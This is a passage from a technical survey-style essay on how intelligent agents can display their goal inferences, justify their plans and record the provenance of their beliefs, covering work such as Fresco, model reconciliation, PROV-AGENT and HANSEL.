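If the interview fitted all the listed tasks equally badly, the percentages would be nearly equal, and a user could see that the agent couldn't tell what was happening. But one listed task usually fits better than the others, so the screen shows a higher percentage for it even when the fit is poor.

The recogniser has the information to give a warning. When people follow one of the most efficient plans for a task, the fitting plan is at least as efficient as the avoiding plan, so the likelihood is at least 0.5. When every task on the list falls well below that, people are either taking detours or doing something not on the list. In the earlier example, the screen showed 87 percent for the merger meeting, but its likelihood was only 0.12, which should already have raised some doubt. A display could show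 the likelihood next to the percentage.

A designer could also add "none of these" to the list. It has no plans and therefore no costs, so the designer would have to choose its likelihood. With a likelihood of 0.1 and equal priors, "none of these" would get about 85 percent in the job interview, while the tour would still get 81 percent after the first stop at the wall. But 0.1 is arbitrary, and a higher value would make the agent useless with people who dawdle.

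Systems that respond to explicit requests have an easier version of the problem. *SmartIntent* (2026) uses language models to control building equipment, and its tests include requests for devices that don't exist and requests unrelated to the home. The correct behaviour is to send no device commands and return a suitable reply. An agent like Mr. Jones receives no request, so it has to notice by itself that nothing on its list applies.

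### The model of actions is right

An error in the model of actions can leave the percentages unchanged or remove a task altogether. The configuration file that wrongly requires a lawyer at every acquisitions meeting could do either. If the planner can assume that a lawyer will arrive, it adds that step to both the fitting plan and the avoiding plan. The extra cost cancels out, so D and the percentage stay the same. Only the explanatory plan would reveal the mistake, because it would include somebody who isn't there. If the file lists no lawyer among the people who could come, no plan can achieve the task, and its percentage drops to zero however long Mishal and Jeff talk about buying Kawasaki.

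Errors that affect only one of the two plans do change the percentages. For example, if the file didn't include the possibility that a visitor asks for similar companies during a tour, a single such request would make the agent rule out the tour completely.

*Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models* (2018) presents a method for recognizing goals when the model leaves some details open. The method considers the many complete models that the incomplete one could stand for and looks for steps that the goals would require. It remained accurate at most levels of incompleteness. This helps when a developer knows that something is uncertain, but the file listed the lawyer as a plain fact.

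### The observations are correct

The algorithm handles missing observations fairly well, since the planner can fill gaps. False observations are much worse, because every plan that fits must contain them. If the speech recogniser had misheard a visitor and nobody had asked for companies similar to Kawasaki, the tour's probability would still fall from 89 to 13 percent. More evidence of a tour could not raise the tour's likelihood again. It could only make the merger meeting fit even worse, so the screen might show the wrong task for several minutes before the tour recovered.

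*Plan Recognition as Planning Revisited* (2016) relaxes this requirement by combining the cost of a plan with separate terms for missing and noisy observations. A tour could then skip the misheard request for a penalty instead of taking four extra steps to include it. The method accepts observations of facts as well as actions, which suits a room where many observations take the form "Jeff is present".

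Gaps can still do harm when the missing item is the one that matters. *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which tests goal inference for smart glasses, describes a man who says he is looking for his keys. The transcript came out empty, and the model got his goal wrong. In Mr. Jones, a gap like this would leave the tasks' probabilities closer to their priors, or to whatever people's positions suggest.

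### Goal recognition by 2026

Later methods have mostly tried to remove the repeated planning or the assumption of efficiency. Many use *landmarks*, which are steps that every plan for a goal must include. A recogniser can find them in advance, at least approximately, and then score each goal by the share of its landmarks that people have already completed. In recent tests, which included the block-stacking domain, this took 1.7 to 4.5 seconds per problem. The score comes with a reason that is easy to display, such as "three of the five necessary steps for a merger meeting have happened", though it is not a probability. The score is also absolute, so a low score for every task would be visible.

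Other methods learn from examples. Maynard and colleagues found that neural networks predicted goals more accurately and earlier than the cost-based method in five artificial domains. Their networks produce probabilities but no plan that could be shown as the reason for them.

*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) deals directly with habits. Its example is a person who always walks to the grocery store through a park to the north, although going east first is just as short. When this person sets out to the east, an efficiency-based recogniser rates the store and the office as equally likely, while anyone who knew the habit would guess the office. GRAIL learns a separate policy, a rule for choosing actions, from demonstrations of each goal, then picks the goal whose policy would have chosen actions most similar to those observed.

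Elhadad and colleagues built a simulated version with two goals and showed the recognisers the first 20 to 40 percent of each path. GRAIL identified every goal correctly. A comparison method that had learned efficient behaviour by trial and error scored between 0.3 and 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which was no better than guessing. A similar recogniser could learn from demonstrations of Mishal and Jeff's previous meetings that they always stop at the wall. But GRAIL also needs a closed list of goals, and its scores measure similarity rather than calibrated probability. Elhadad and colleagues name both as problems for future work. A display could use the scores to rank the tasks, but showing them as percentages would wrongly imply that they are calibrated probabilities.

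Language models can score possible goals and give reasons when asked. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) gave four models a description of the possible actions, a list of goals and part of a plan. Each model had to assign the goals scores that added up to 1, name the most likely goals and then explain its reasoning. The table shows, for four domains, how often the models included the true goal among those they named.

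| Recogniser | 10% of actions observed | All actions observed |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8% | 98.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 44.8% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 24.5% |

GPT-OSS's early lead is partly due to naming more goals. With 10 percent of the actions, it named 4.9 on average, while the landmarks method named 1.3. With all the actions, GPT-OSS named only 1.3 and was still nearly always right. This small open model probably beat GPT-5.4 in part because it generated more tokens before answering, roughly 7,000 to 11,000 per problem compared with about 1,200. GPT-4o hardly improved with ten times as much evidence. If its percentages were shown on a screen, they might still move as people talked, which could give the impression that it was learning from the conversation.

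The explanations were less reliable than the scores. In one case GPT-4o identified facts that distinguished the goals but gave every goal the same score. In another it wrote that no goal mentioned a certain block, when several did. The prompt asked for the explanation after the scores, so the explanation could not have influenced them, and Gusmão and colleagues suggest reversing the order. They also found that models paid less attention to goals in the middle of the list, and that GPT-4o tended to favour the first one. If Mr. Jones worked this way, moving "tour" to the top of the configuration file might make tours look more likely on the screen.

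Some recent systems divide the work differently. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model proposes hypotheses about what an agent prefers and estimates how likely each action would be under each hypothesis. Ordinary code then applies Bayes' rule. *AutoToM* (2025) also uses a language model to propose hypotheses and estimate the individual probabilities, then combines them mathematically. These systems suit a display because a viewer can inspect each step. If the merger meeting hypothesis has a probability of 87 percent, she can see that this depends on a high estimate for "people in a merger meeting would stop at the demonstration wall", and disagree with that estimate. However, the estimates come from the language model's general knowledge rather than from a calculated plan.

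Because these systems write their own hypotheses, they could in principle add "job interview" to the list. A smart-glasses test by Veerabadran and colleagues suggests how difficult that is. They recorded 29 hours of video from 348 people acting out everyday situations, each with a known goal such as finding out whether an item can be recycled. GPT-4.1 chose the right goal from four options 87.7 percent of the time. When it had to produce a goal without options, an automatic judge gave its answers an average score of 0.55, on a scale where 1 was relevant, 0.5 borderline and 0 irrelevant. The two scores are not strictly comparable, but every model tested did better with the options. Larger models did better within each family, so newer ones have probably improved on these figures. If a model still leaves the job interview off its list, though, the percentages for the remaining hypotheses will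 add up to 100 under Bayes' rule anyway.

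## Why the agent chose its plan

Once Mr. Jones has inferred that Mishal and Jeff are comparing companies, it can plan its own steps to help them. A display can show how the planner found that plan, including the partial plans it abandoned. It can also show why the plan is good, given what the agent believes about the room and the available actions.

The search is mainly useful to developers, while Jeff wants to know what each step contributes and why this plan is better than others. Much of the earlier work on visualising planning showed only the search, so Chakraborti and colleagues built Fresco, a viewer that shows the reasons for a plan.

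A viewer can check these reasons without knowing anything about the search. Chakraborti and colleagues explain in their 2020 survey that whether a plan is optimal depends on the model, not on the search algorithm. The model describes the starting situation, the goal and the actions. Two planners that search in completely different ways can therefore share an explanation, which justifies the plan but doesn't describe how the agent found it.

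### Preconditions, effects and causal links

Suppose the agent has a four-step plan for the meeting, and each step has a cost of 1. A *precondition* is a fact that must be true before a step can happen. An *effect* is a fact that the step makes true or false.

| Step | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the acquisitions application | Screen on; screen free | Application open | Screen free |
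| 2. Retrieve companies similar to Kawasaki Motors | Application open; network connected | List available | |
| 3. Ask for preferences | List available; Mishal present; Jeff present | Preferences known | |
| 4. Rank the companies | List available; preferences known | Ranking available | |

A *causal link* runs from a step that makes a fact true to a later step that needs it, as long as nothing in between makes the fact false. Following the links forward from a step shows why it is in the plan. For example, the agent opens the application because it can't retrieve the list otherwise, and it needs the list to rank the companies.

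This plan has 14 preconditions and effects, or *conditions* for short, and four causal links, which is still few enough for a person to understand. Fresco's published example, in which a group compares options, states preferences and ranks the results, has 30 conditions. Chakraborti and colleagues found that diagrams showing every condition and link became cluttered even for moderately sized problems, so they needed a principled way to leave some out.

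### Telling people only what they lack

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues developed *model reconciliation* for robots in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017). A good plan can look wrong to a person whose mental model differs from the agent's model. In this method, an explanation corrects the person's model so that the plan looks right.

One example is a Fetch robot that has to carry a block to another place. It can drive safely only with its arm tucked in and its torso lowered, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The robot therefore plans to pick up the block, tuck its arm, drive and put the block down. A person who knows none of this expects it to skip the tucking. Telling her that driving requires a tucked arm is enough, without mentioning the torso, because the robot's plan is then optimal in her model too.

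Let π* be the agent's cheapest plan and M̂ the person's model after the explanation. The explanation is *complete* if the plan costs no more in that model than the best plan there:

C(π*, M̂) = C*(M̂)

A *minimally complete explanation* is a complete explanation that makes the fewest corrections to the person's model. Each correction must bring that model closer to the agent's, so the agent can leave facts out but can't invent them.

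To find such an explanation, the algorithm tries single corrections to the person's model, then pairs, and so on until the agent's plan is optimal in the corrected model. Each attempt requires solving another planning problem. For one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds when the two models differed in three places and almost two hours when they differed in ten. The block-stacking explanations needed only two or three corrections out of ten, but those for delivery problems needed four or five out of five.

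A short explanation can also become inadequate as the person learns more about the robot's model. If she learns that the robot must lower its torso before driving, but not that tucking the arm does this, she will think the robot has forgotten a step. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a longer kind of explanation that remains valid whatever else she learns about the model. In this example, it would tell her that driving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers the torso.

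### Fresco and the empty model

Fresco doesn't know what Mishal and Jeff believe, so it treats the viewer as having an *empty model*. This contains the same actions and goal as the agent's model, but no preconditions, no effects and no facts about the starting situation. Fresco then works as follows:

1. A parser reads the agent's model and checks that it is valid.
2. A planner called Fast Downward produces the plan.
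3. An explanation generator looks for a smallest set of conditions that would make this plan optimal if someone added them to the empty model.
4. Fresco draws the plan in a web browser, with preconditions in blue, facts that become true in green and facts that become false in red. It greys out every condition outside the smallest set.

The explanation generator still ran as a separate program when Chakraborti and colleagues described the system. Users could also open a single action to see the causal links into and out of it.

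Suppose that for the four-step plan, the generator adds only the fact that ranking the companies produces a ranking. The optimal plan is then to rank them immediately, and the other three steps look unnecessary. To make them necessary, the generator has to add a causal link from each. The smallest set contains seven of the 14 conditions: the four facts that the steps make true and the preconditions "application open", "list available" and "preferences known". The conditions about the screen, the network and who is present all turn grey.

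In the published example, Fresco greyed out only 11 of the 30 conditions, probably because a viewer who knows nothing needs a reason for every step.

A grey condition can still be necessary. The agent can't retrieve the list if the network is down, but "network connected" is grey because no step in the plan makes it true. The greying affects which mistakes a viewer is likely to notice. Suppose the configuration file wrongly requires a lawyer, and the plan includes a step to wait for one. Fresco must then keep the lawyer precondition in colour, because it is the reason for the wait. But if the file also wrongly lists a lawyer as already in the room, the precondition turns grey, and a viewer is more likely to miss the mistakes.

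The smallest set also leaves out every action outside the plan, because those actions have no effects in the empty model and so can't form an alternative plan. Chakraborti and colleagues say the view shows why the chosen actions are better than the alternatives. It does so for alternatives that skip a step, but it can't show why the agent retrieved a new list instead of loading an old one.

### Choosing between equally small explanations

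There can be several smallest sets. In the four-step plan, "list available" is a precondition of both asking for preferences and ranking the companies, and colouring it in either place makes all four steps necessary. If Jeff wonders why the agent didn't ask for his preferences at the start, he needs to see that asking requires the list, but nothing in the algorithm favours that version. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that the system could learn what users want to see. Their 2020 survey cites an experiment in which people valued some explanations more than others that were equivalent in theory.

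The empty model causes more trouble when the viewer already believes something false. Suppose Jeff thinks that last week's list is still stored in the room. He could understand everything Fresco shows in colour and still think that opening the application and retrieving a list are unnecessary. He needs to drop his false belief, but an explanation that starts from an empty model can only add conditions.

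Full model reconciliation can remove a false belief, but only if the agent knows that Jeff holds it. The 2017 method assumed that the person's model was known. According to the survey, later methods find explanations that work for several possible models, or infer the person's model from the question they ask. Another method learns to predict which information will make a step acceptable to the user. This avoids modelling the user's beliefs explicitly, but according to the survey, it may produce explanations that people find satisfying but aren't true.

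### Do people explain plans this way?

A second paper with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), tested the method on people. Twenty-two participants explained a robot's routes to a teammate by marking corrections on the teammate's outdated map. Twelve had only to show that each route was valid and optimal, and they usually marked every difference between the maps. The other ten were also told to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. People can evidently produce such explanations, but they don't seem to prefer them unless asked to be brief. Some participants also compared the route's cost with that of other routes, which the method doesn't do.

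The paper reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which people judged a simulated robot's routes. The 27 participants gained 50 points for a correct judgement, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for requesting an explanation. After a complete explanation, "optimal" was always the right answer, so someone who just trusted the robot would have done well. Some explanations proved only that the route was valid, and participants mostly judged those routes correctly too, which is better evidence that they understood the explanations. But the study had no comparison group without explanations, and all the differences concerned whether paths were open or blocked, which is probably easier to grasp than the preconditions of an action.

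An agent can avoid explaining itself by doing what people expect, but its plan may then be less efficient. In the experiment, the robot's optimal plans had an average cost of 5.5 and took 2.5 corrections to explain. Plans that already looked optimal on the participant's map needed no corrections, but had a cost of 16. A compromise had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction. Participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the plan already matched their map, perhaps because a wrong answer carried a larger penalty than a request.

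### Several plans side by side

Fresco can also display several of the lowest-cost plans for the same goal, and the published example shows three. Chakraborti and colleagues consider this useful when a group needs to weigh options before deciding. They add that people's choices among the plans can reveal preferences that are hard to write into a model in advance.

Suppose the four-step plan asks Mishal and Jeff for their preferences aloud, while a five-step alternative sends the questions to their phones. If the screen shows only the four-step plan, Jeff may not realise that asking aloud was a choice. If he sees both and picks the longer one, the agent learns that he cares about something its costs leave out, perhaps privacy. The display also shows how much the choice matters, since an alternative that costs 5 is much closer to the agent's plan than one that costs 12. However, the lowest-cost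 plans can be nearly identical, and showing three that differ only in whom the agent asks first would reveal very little.

Users can also suggest the alternative themselves. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes a method that turns a question such as "why didn't you ask us first?" into a constraint on the planning problem. The planner then looks for the best plan that satisfies it. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) presents a web tool that compares this plan with the original on measures such as duration and number of steps. If asking first would take ten minutes longer, Jeff can decide whether asking is worth the delay. This method doesn't require the system to guess what Jeff believed, but it only works if he thinks of the question.

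Sometimes no plan can achieve everything a person wants. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, gave 131 people 19 goals for a family's afternoon, which could not all fit. The participants knew how many points each goal was worth, but the planner did not have this information. When someone asked why a goal was missing from the plan, the system identified the goals that conflicted with it. For example, cooking dinner clashes with taking the children to a match, so the parent has to give up one of them. These explanations help people work out what they want most without having to give the planner their preferences.

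One group chose questions from templates, while the other could also type their own, which a language model translated for the planner. The people who used the language model found the explanations more helpful, but their plans scored hardly any better, averaging 20.8 out of 27 points compared with 20.5. The study had no group without explanations, though an earlier study found this kind of explanation better than none.

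### Plans written in natural language

Language-model agents often write their plans as lists of steps in ordinary prose and state few of the preconditions. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about the plans that coding agents write before changing any code. One described a plan that depended on a connection between two systems. A network restriction documented in another team's wiki made the connection impossible, but nothing in the plan revealed the problem.

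Readers can easily miss such flaws. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people saw an agent's plans for six everyday tasks, and three of the plans were flawed. One flawed plan combined two currency transactions in a single step, although the agent could carry out only one action per step. Depending on the task and the experimental condition, only 3 to 27 percent of participants judged correctly whether to trust the flawed plans. For the other three plans, 75 to 97 percent did, but people who trusted almost every plan would produce the same pattern. Letting participants edit the plans slightly improved the one with the combined transactions, from 2.0 to about 2.4 out of 5, but lowered the average scores of the three perfect plans to between 4.3 and 4.8. The agent used GPT-3.5, so newer agents would probably make fewer mistakes of this kind, but readers may still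 have trouble spotting them.

Newer interfaces add some of the structure that Fresco gets from its planner. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) displays a language model's plan as an editable graph of tasks with inputs and outputs. The connections in the graph resemble causal links. *Plover* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer screen, keeps a proposed revision separate from the current plan so the user can evaluate it before accepting it.

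Waypoint, Felder and colleagues' system, comes closest to Fresco. It marks the assumptions behind a plan and the evidence for each, lists rejected alternatives, and hides details that only the agent needs. These correspond to Fresco's preconditions, alternative plans and greyed-out conditions. But Fresco calculates which conditions make the plan optimal, while Waypoint has the agent reread its draft and look for premises that it used but didn't state. The agent may overlook some, and the assumptions it lists may be plausible but not drive its behaviour.

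Felder and colleagues had 16 developers plan one software feature with Waypoint and another with their coding agent's usual planning mode. With Waypoint, they felt more in control and better able to judge the plan's assumptions, but they spent 18 minutes on review and revision instead of 8. They did not score significantly better on a comprehension quiz, though the quiz had only three questions, of which one was about the plan.

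When the agents then carried out the accepted plans, they followed 31 of the 33 requests that developers had added to Waypoint plans, compared with 11 of the 18 added to ordinary plans. Waypoint also instructed the agents to check their work against the plan's criteria and record the evidence, so this difference may have little to do with how it displayed the plans.

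## Where a belief came from

A plan can be optimal given what the agent believes and still fail because one of those beliefs came from a bad source. If Mr. Jones has mistaken a visitor for Jeff, it will ask the visitor for Jeff's preferences. To catch the error, someone has to trace the belief to the camera frame and face match that produced it.

A record of *provenance* makes it possible to trace where a belief came from. The World Wide Web Consortium's standard *PROV-DM* (2013) defines provenance as a record of the people, institutions, things and activities involved in producing, influencing or delivering a piece of data. The definition is broad enough to cover the path the data took, the evidence that supports a conclusion, and the causes that influenced the conclusion, even though these three can differ.

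Suppose a newer meeting assistant, built around a language model, keeps notes between meetings. One note, "Jeff led a tour last Tuesday", is false because Ana led it. When Mishal and Jeff walk in to discuss acquisitions, the assistant reads the note and puts the tour slides on the wall.

The path runs from last Tuesday's face match to the note, and then to today's decision. The note also influenced that decision, since the assistant would not have opened the slides without it. But the note doesn't support the belief that a tour is under way, because even if Jeff had led last week's tour, that would be almost no evidence about today's meeting.

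Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) organize *From Agent Traces to Trust*, their survey of tracing methods for language-model agents, around this distinction. They point out that a false memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. But a false item can still provide support, because they define an item as supporting a conclusion if its content, taken as given, is a good enough reason for it. For example, a false note that read "Jeff has booked the room for a tour today" would support the belief until someone checked the calendar.

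### Two meanings behind one button

Chakraborti and colleagues use "provenance" in two senses when they describe Mr. Jones's display. For the button beside each task, it means the explanatory plan from plan recognition. For the top layer as a whole, it means the information taken from the lower layers, such as who is present, where they are and what they intend by their words.

The plan supports the belief by showing that a merger meeting would explain a stop at the demonstration wall followed by a request for similar companies. The facts from the lower layers are only the last part of the path. Someone who doubts that Jeff is present still needs the camera frame.

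Neither reliably shows influence. For example, the merger meeting rose from 11 to 87 percent only because the tour had become a worse fit. A user who pressed the merger meeting's button to find out why would see the same sensible plan as before, which did not explain the change.

### Entities, activities and agents

PROV-DM is the core of a family of standards called PROV, which gives different systems a common vocabulary for provenance. It has three basic types. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a camera frame or an idea. An *activity*, such as matching a face, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. The term covers people and organisations as well as AI agents, so the colleague who wrote Mr. Jones's configuration file would be an agent.

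The main relations record that an activity used or generated an entity, that one entity derives from another, and that an agent was responsible. Something that changes can be recorded as several entities. In W3C's example, a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge can be separate entities, and the drive between them is an activity. Likewise, the merger meeting at 11 percent and the same meeting at 87 percent are two entities, each with its own history. Plans are also entities, so a record can include where the plan behind the button came from.

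The path alone can't establish that one thing was derived from another. In another of W3C's examples, a painter mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity of painting used the paint and generated a picture, but the picture would not normally count as derived from that paint. Derivation also requires some influence, and PROV does not specify how to decide whether there was any.

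### From a camera frame to 87 percent

Chakraborti and colleagues describe the components of such a graph for Mr. Jones in enough detail to sketch one, though they did not publish one themselves. The table traces the 87 percent for the merger meeting up from the sensors. Each row lists an activity and the entities it used and generated.

| Activity | Used | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling a camera | Live video | Camera frame |
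| Recognising faces | Camera frame, staff photographs | "Mishal and Jeff are present" |
| Locating people | Camera frame | "They have stopped at the wall" |
| Recognising speech | Microphone recording | Transcript |
| Classifying language | Transcript | "One of them asked for similar companies" |
| Planning | The quoted observations, configuration file | Two plans for each task, with costs |
| Calculating probabilities | Plan costs, priors, the constant b | Merger meeting 87%, tour 13% |

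The responsible agents would include IBM's Watson Conversation service for the classification, the Fast Downward planner for the plans, and whoever wrote the configuration file.

A user who asks "how does it know?" would start at the 87 percent and work back to the frame and the recording. A developer who discovers that the configuration file gives the wrong location for a camera would work forward from that camera's frames to every belief that needs rechecking.

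Unlike the button, this graph includes the tour's plan costs, so it contains the cause of the jump. It may also include inputs that had no effect on the result. For example, the planner received the observation that Jeff was present. If anyone could have made the request, replacing Jeff with Ana would not change any cost or percentage, but the graph would still connect Jeff's face to the 87 percent.

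### Recording a language-model agent

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to agents that use language models. Such agents often call their tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. In PROV-AGENT, each tool call and each model call is an activity, and each prompt and response is an entity. The record also includes the model's name, provider and settings. A programmer adds one line of code to each tool and sends model calls through a wrapper, and the software then records all this while the agent runs.

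The paper's example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. As the printer builds each layer, sensors supply data, a physics model predicts the results of possible settings for the coming layers, and a scoring routine rates them. The agent then asks GPT-4o to choose. Each choice feeds into the next, and a print can have thousands of layers, so one bad choice can affect many later ones.

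With the graph, an engineer who finds a surprising choice at layer 2 can retrieve the scores, the prompt and the response behind it, then trace forwards to see which later decisions it affected. Souza and colleagues demonstrated such queries on a workflow that imitates the real one, because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished. The demonstration shows that this information can be retrieved from the record, but it did not test whether the record helps engineers find faults faster.

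### The execution graph and the evidence view

PROV has no relation for support, because support depends on comparing the content of two items. Wang and colleagues add a support relation. Their *execution graph* has nodes for items with content, such as documents, notes and claims, and for events, such as tool calls. Nine kinds of link connect the nodes, and the table groups these links by what someone would have to do to establish them.

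| What the link is about | Kinds of link | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one item backs or undermines another | Support, contradict, invalidate | Read both and judge |
| Whether one item's content came from another's | Derive | Compare the contents |
| Whether something caused or shaped a step | Trigger, depend on | Remove or change it and run the agent again |
| What went into a step, came out or was replaced | Use, generate, update | Usually, read the log |

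The note about Jeff *triggered* the opening of the slides, because the assistant would not have opened any slides without it. If the assistant had been going to open some slides anyway and the note only affected which ones, the step would *depend on* the note. Two steps are not linked just because one follows the other, since an agent can send an email straight after an unrelated web search.

Several links can connect the same two nodes, and a missing one can be informative. For example, a summary that misstates a price listed on a page derives from the page, but the page doesn't support it.

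The *evidence view* is a smaller graph computed from the full one. It keeps only the kinds of link in the first two rows of the table. It adds a *candidate* link wherever content could have passed from an item to a claim through the agent's steps, but nobody has yet judged whether the item supports the claim. In one worked example, Wang and colleagues keep seven of 20 links and add four candidates. From one of the candidates, an auditor can see that a discredited memory may have reached the final answer.

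For the assistant with the false note, the evidence view would drop the trigger link, which explains the slides. If the assistant had written "this is a tour" in a step that read the note, a candidate link would connect the note to that claim, and a reviewer could reject that link. If the assistant had gone straight to the slides, there would be no claim to link to. The evidence view may therefore be enough for checking an answer, but a display that explains actions needs the execution graph.

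### How a link got into the record

Wang and colleagues also label each link with its origin:

- *Instrumented* links come from the software that runs the agent, which logs them as they happen. An example is that a step received a certain document.
- *Inferred* links come from a person or a model that judges the record afterwards.
- *Declared* links come from the agent itself, as when it cites a source.
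- *Derived* links come from a calculation on the rest of the graph. Candidate links are the only kind.

A log can show that a document was in the agent's prompt, but however detailed, it generally can't show that the agent would have acted differently without the document. Showing that takes a rerun or some way of tracking the information through the system. Wang and colleagues therefore advise designers of auditable agents to log each step, then put their remaining effort into replaying runs and setting rules for judging support. Recording every token would take more resources and still not link the information to the agent's actions.

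A language model's stated reasons are declared links. In PROV-AGENT, an engineer who asks for the reasoning behind a printer setting gets GPT-4o's response. The record is good evidence that the model wrote those reasons, but not that they determined its choice. A display could use solid lines for instrumented links and dotted lines for declared ones, to distinguish pages the model received from pages it cited.

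### Rebuilding links from a plain log

Many agents leave only a chronological log. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTTRAILS*, built a prototype that tries to recover the missing links afterwards:

1. It collects identifying strings from each tool's output, such as file names, record numbers and web addresses.
2. If one of those strings appears in the input to a later call, it links the earlier output to that call.
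3. It looks for weaker clues, such as shared search terms or column names, and stores these matches as candidates.
4. A language model proposes changes to the draft graph. The system accepts only changes that refer to existing nodes, respect the order of events and fit the graph's format.

The graph keeps the exact matches, the candidates and the model's changes distinguishable, so a viewer can decide how far to rely on each.

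In one case, an agent calculated a frequency for a hypothetical hydrogen atom. The rebuilt graph showed several physical quantities feeding into one constant, which fed into two separate energy calculations. The log contained the same calls, but a reader would have had to work out from the numbers how the calls were connected.

Even an exact match can point to the wrong source. If the user's request already contained a file name, the agent may have copied it from there rather than from the earlier output. Wu and colleagues have hand-labelled 234 correct links in ten logs and call their preliminary results promising, but they give no accuracy figures and acknowledge that no benchmark of correct links exists. They also have not tuned the weights used to match similar steps across runs, or tested the system on very long logs or large collections.

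Other methods lack benchmarks too. None of the 25 entries in Wang and colleagues' catalogue evaluates the complete chain from evidence and tool outputs, through memories and claims, to answers, outside effects and repairs. None supplies correct labels for more than two of the nine kinds of link. Citation benchmarks, for example, label only support links. Wang and colleagues built the catalogue by following citations from 15 starting works, so it may be incomplete.

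A complete benchmark would be hard to build, because careful annotators can draw different graphs of the same run. One might include a page that the agent read but did not need, and another might leave it out. A score against a single "correct" graph would partly measure agreement with one annotator's habits. Wang and colleagues suggest alternatives such as scoring each link separately and giving less weight to links that annotators dispute.

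### Finding the pages that matter

Even a correct graph may contain far more than a user wants to read. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) measured how much of a web agent's record someone needs in order to check its answer. Two researchers labelled every step in 96 runs from two benchmarks. A step counted as evidence if a person would need it to trace or verify the answer, so both finding a price and applying a search filter could count.

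The runs averaged 12.26 steps, of which 3.09, or about a quarter, were evidence. The rest were steps such as page loads, scrolls, failed clicks and abandoned searches. The runs also averaged 5.18 page visits, of which 2.20 contained evidence.

HANSEL uses GPT-5.4 to select the evidence pages and the details to highlight, based on the user's question, the agent's answer and the log. HANSEL then opens those pages live and repeats the agent's searches, clicks and filters. In one run, the agent was asked to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit but searched in Highland Park. A user who notices the highlighted location can correct it on the page and keep the other filters.

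HANSEL reduced 497 page visits to 227. According to the researchers' labels, 80.2 percent of the pages it selected were evidence (its precision), and it found 86.3 percent of all the evidence pages (its recall). It therefore selected about 45 pages that were not evidence and missed about 29 that were. The omissions are probably worse for users, who can dismiss an irrelevant page but may never learn that a relevant one is missing.

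Zhang and colleagues then asked 14 people to check eight answers each, half of which were wrong. They checked four with HANSEL and four with a chat interface that showed the answer with links to its sources. Both interfaces included the step-by-step log. Participants had five minutes per task to accept the agent's answer or submit a better one.

| Measure | HANSEL | Chat interface |
|---|---|---|
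| Average time, when the final answer was correct | 130.4 s | 167.7 s |
| Effort, from 1 to 7, when the final answer was correct | 2.89 | 4.39 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 6.05 | 4.82 |
| Correct final answers | 82.1% | 75.0% |
| Correct when the agent was right | 96.4% | 89.3% |
| Correct when the agent was wrong | 67.9% | 60.7% |

The differences in time, effort and confidence were statistically significant, but the overall difference in accuracy was not. With only 56 trials per interface, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. When the agent was wrong, people using HANSEL still failed to submit the right answer about a third of the time, although their confidence across all tasks was more than a point higher. Some participants checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were correct. Zhang and colleagues warn that people may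 overtrust the evidence they see.

The conditions probably affected the results too. Every task had a single correct answer, and participants knew a researcher was watching, which may have made them check more carefully than they would at home. They worked by remote control over a video call, and some opened pages in a separate browser because the embedded ones were too small to read.

HANSEL favours evidence that supports an agent's answer over evidence of what influenced the agent. Its instructions tell the model to leave out blocked pages and abandoned plans. If a login wall made an agent switch from an official shop to a reseller, the user would see the reseller's price but not the reason for the switch. The pages are also live, so a price may have changed since the agent read it. A stored copy would better record what the agent received.

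But an empty display can be useful. When asked for the nearest wheelchair-accessible bar to a Philadelphia museum, one agent answered from what it called "domain knowledge". HANSEL would have no evidence pages to show for that answer, which should prompt a user to check it.

### Protecting the record from changes

A record is only useful to an outsider if nobody has altered it. None of the agent systems in Wang and colleagues' main comparison is reported to have tamper-evident logs, digital signatures or similar protection. As these systems are described, whoever runs the agent could edit, shorten or reorder the log. This hardly matters to a developer debugging her own agent, but an auditor would have to take the operator's word that the log is unaltered.

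A log is *tamper-evident* if changes to it can be detected. One common method uses hashes, short fingerprints computed from data. Changing the data almost certainly changes its hash. In a *hash chain*, each record includes the hash of the one before, so someone who alters an old record also has to recompute every later one. If an outside party holds a copy of the latest hash, even a completely recomputed chain won't match it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes a version for tool-using agents that anchors the audit trail on a blockchain.

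Recording the chain takes little time or storage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes adding a record whenever information moves between parts of an agent, for example when it reads a page, shortens its working history or acts. It cites a median delay of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event for logs of this kind. A run with a thousand events would need about half a megabyte, plus storage for the full pages and transcripts, which the records identify by hash instead of copying.

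A hash chain does not make the original record correct or complete. If a reviewer wrongly decided that the note about Jeff supported the belief in a tour, the chain would protect that judgement just as it protects the camera frames. It also cannot reveal an event that the software never logged.

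## What the agent keeps, and who may inspect or correct it

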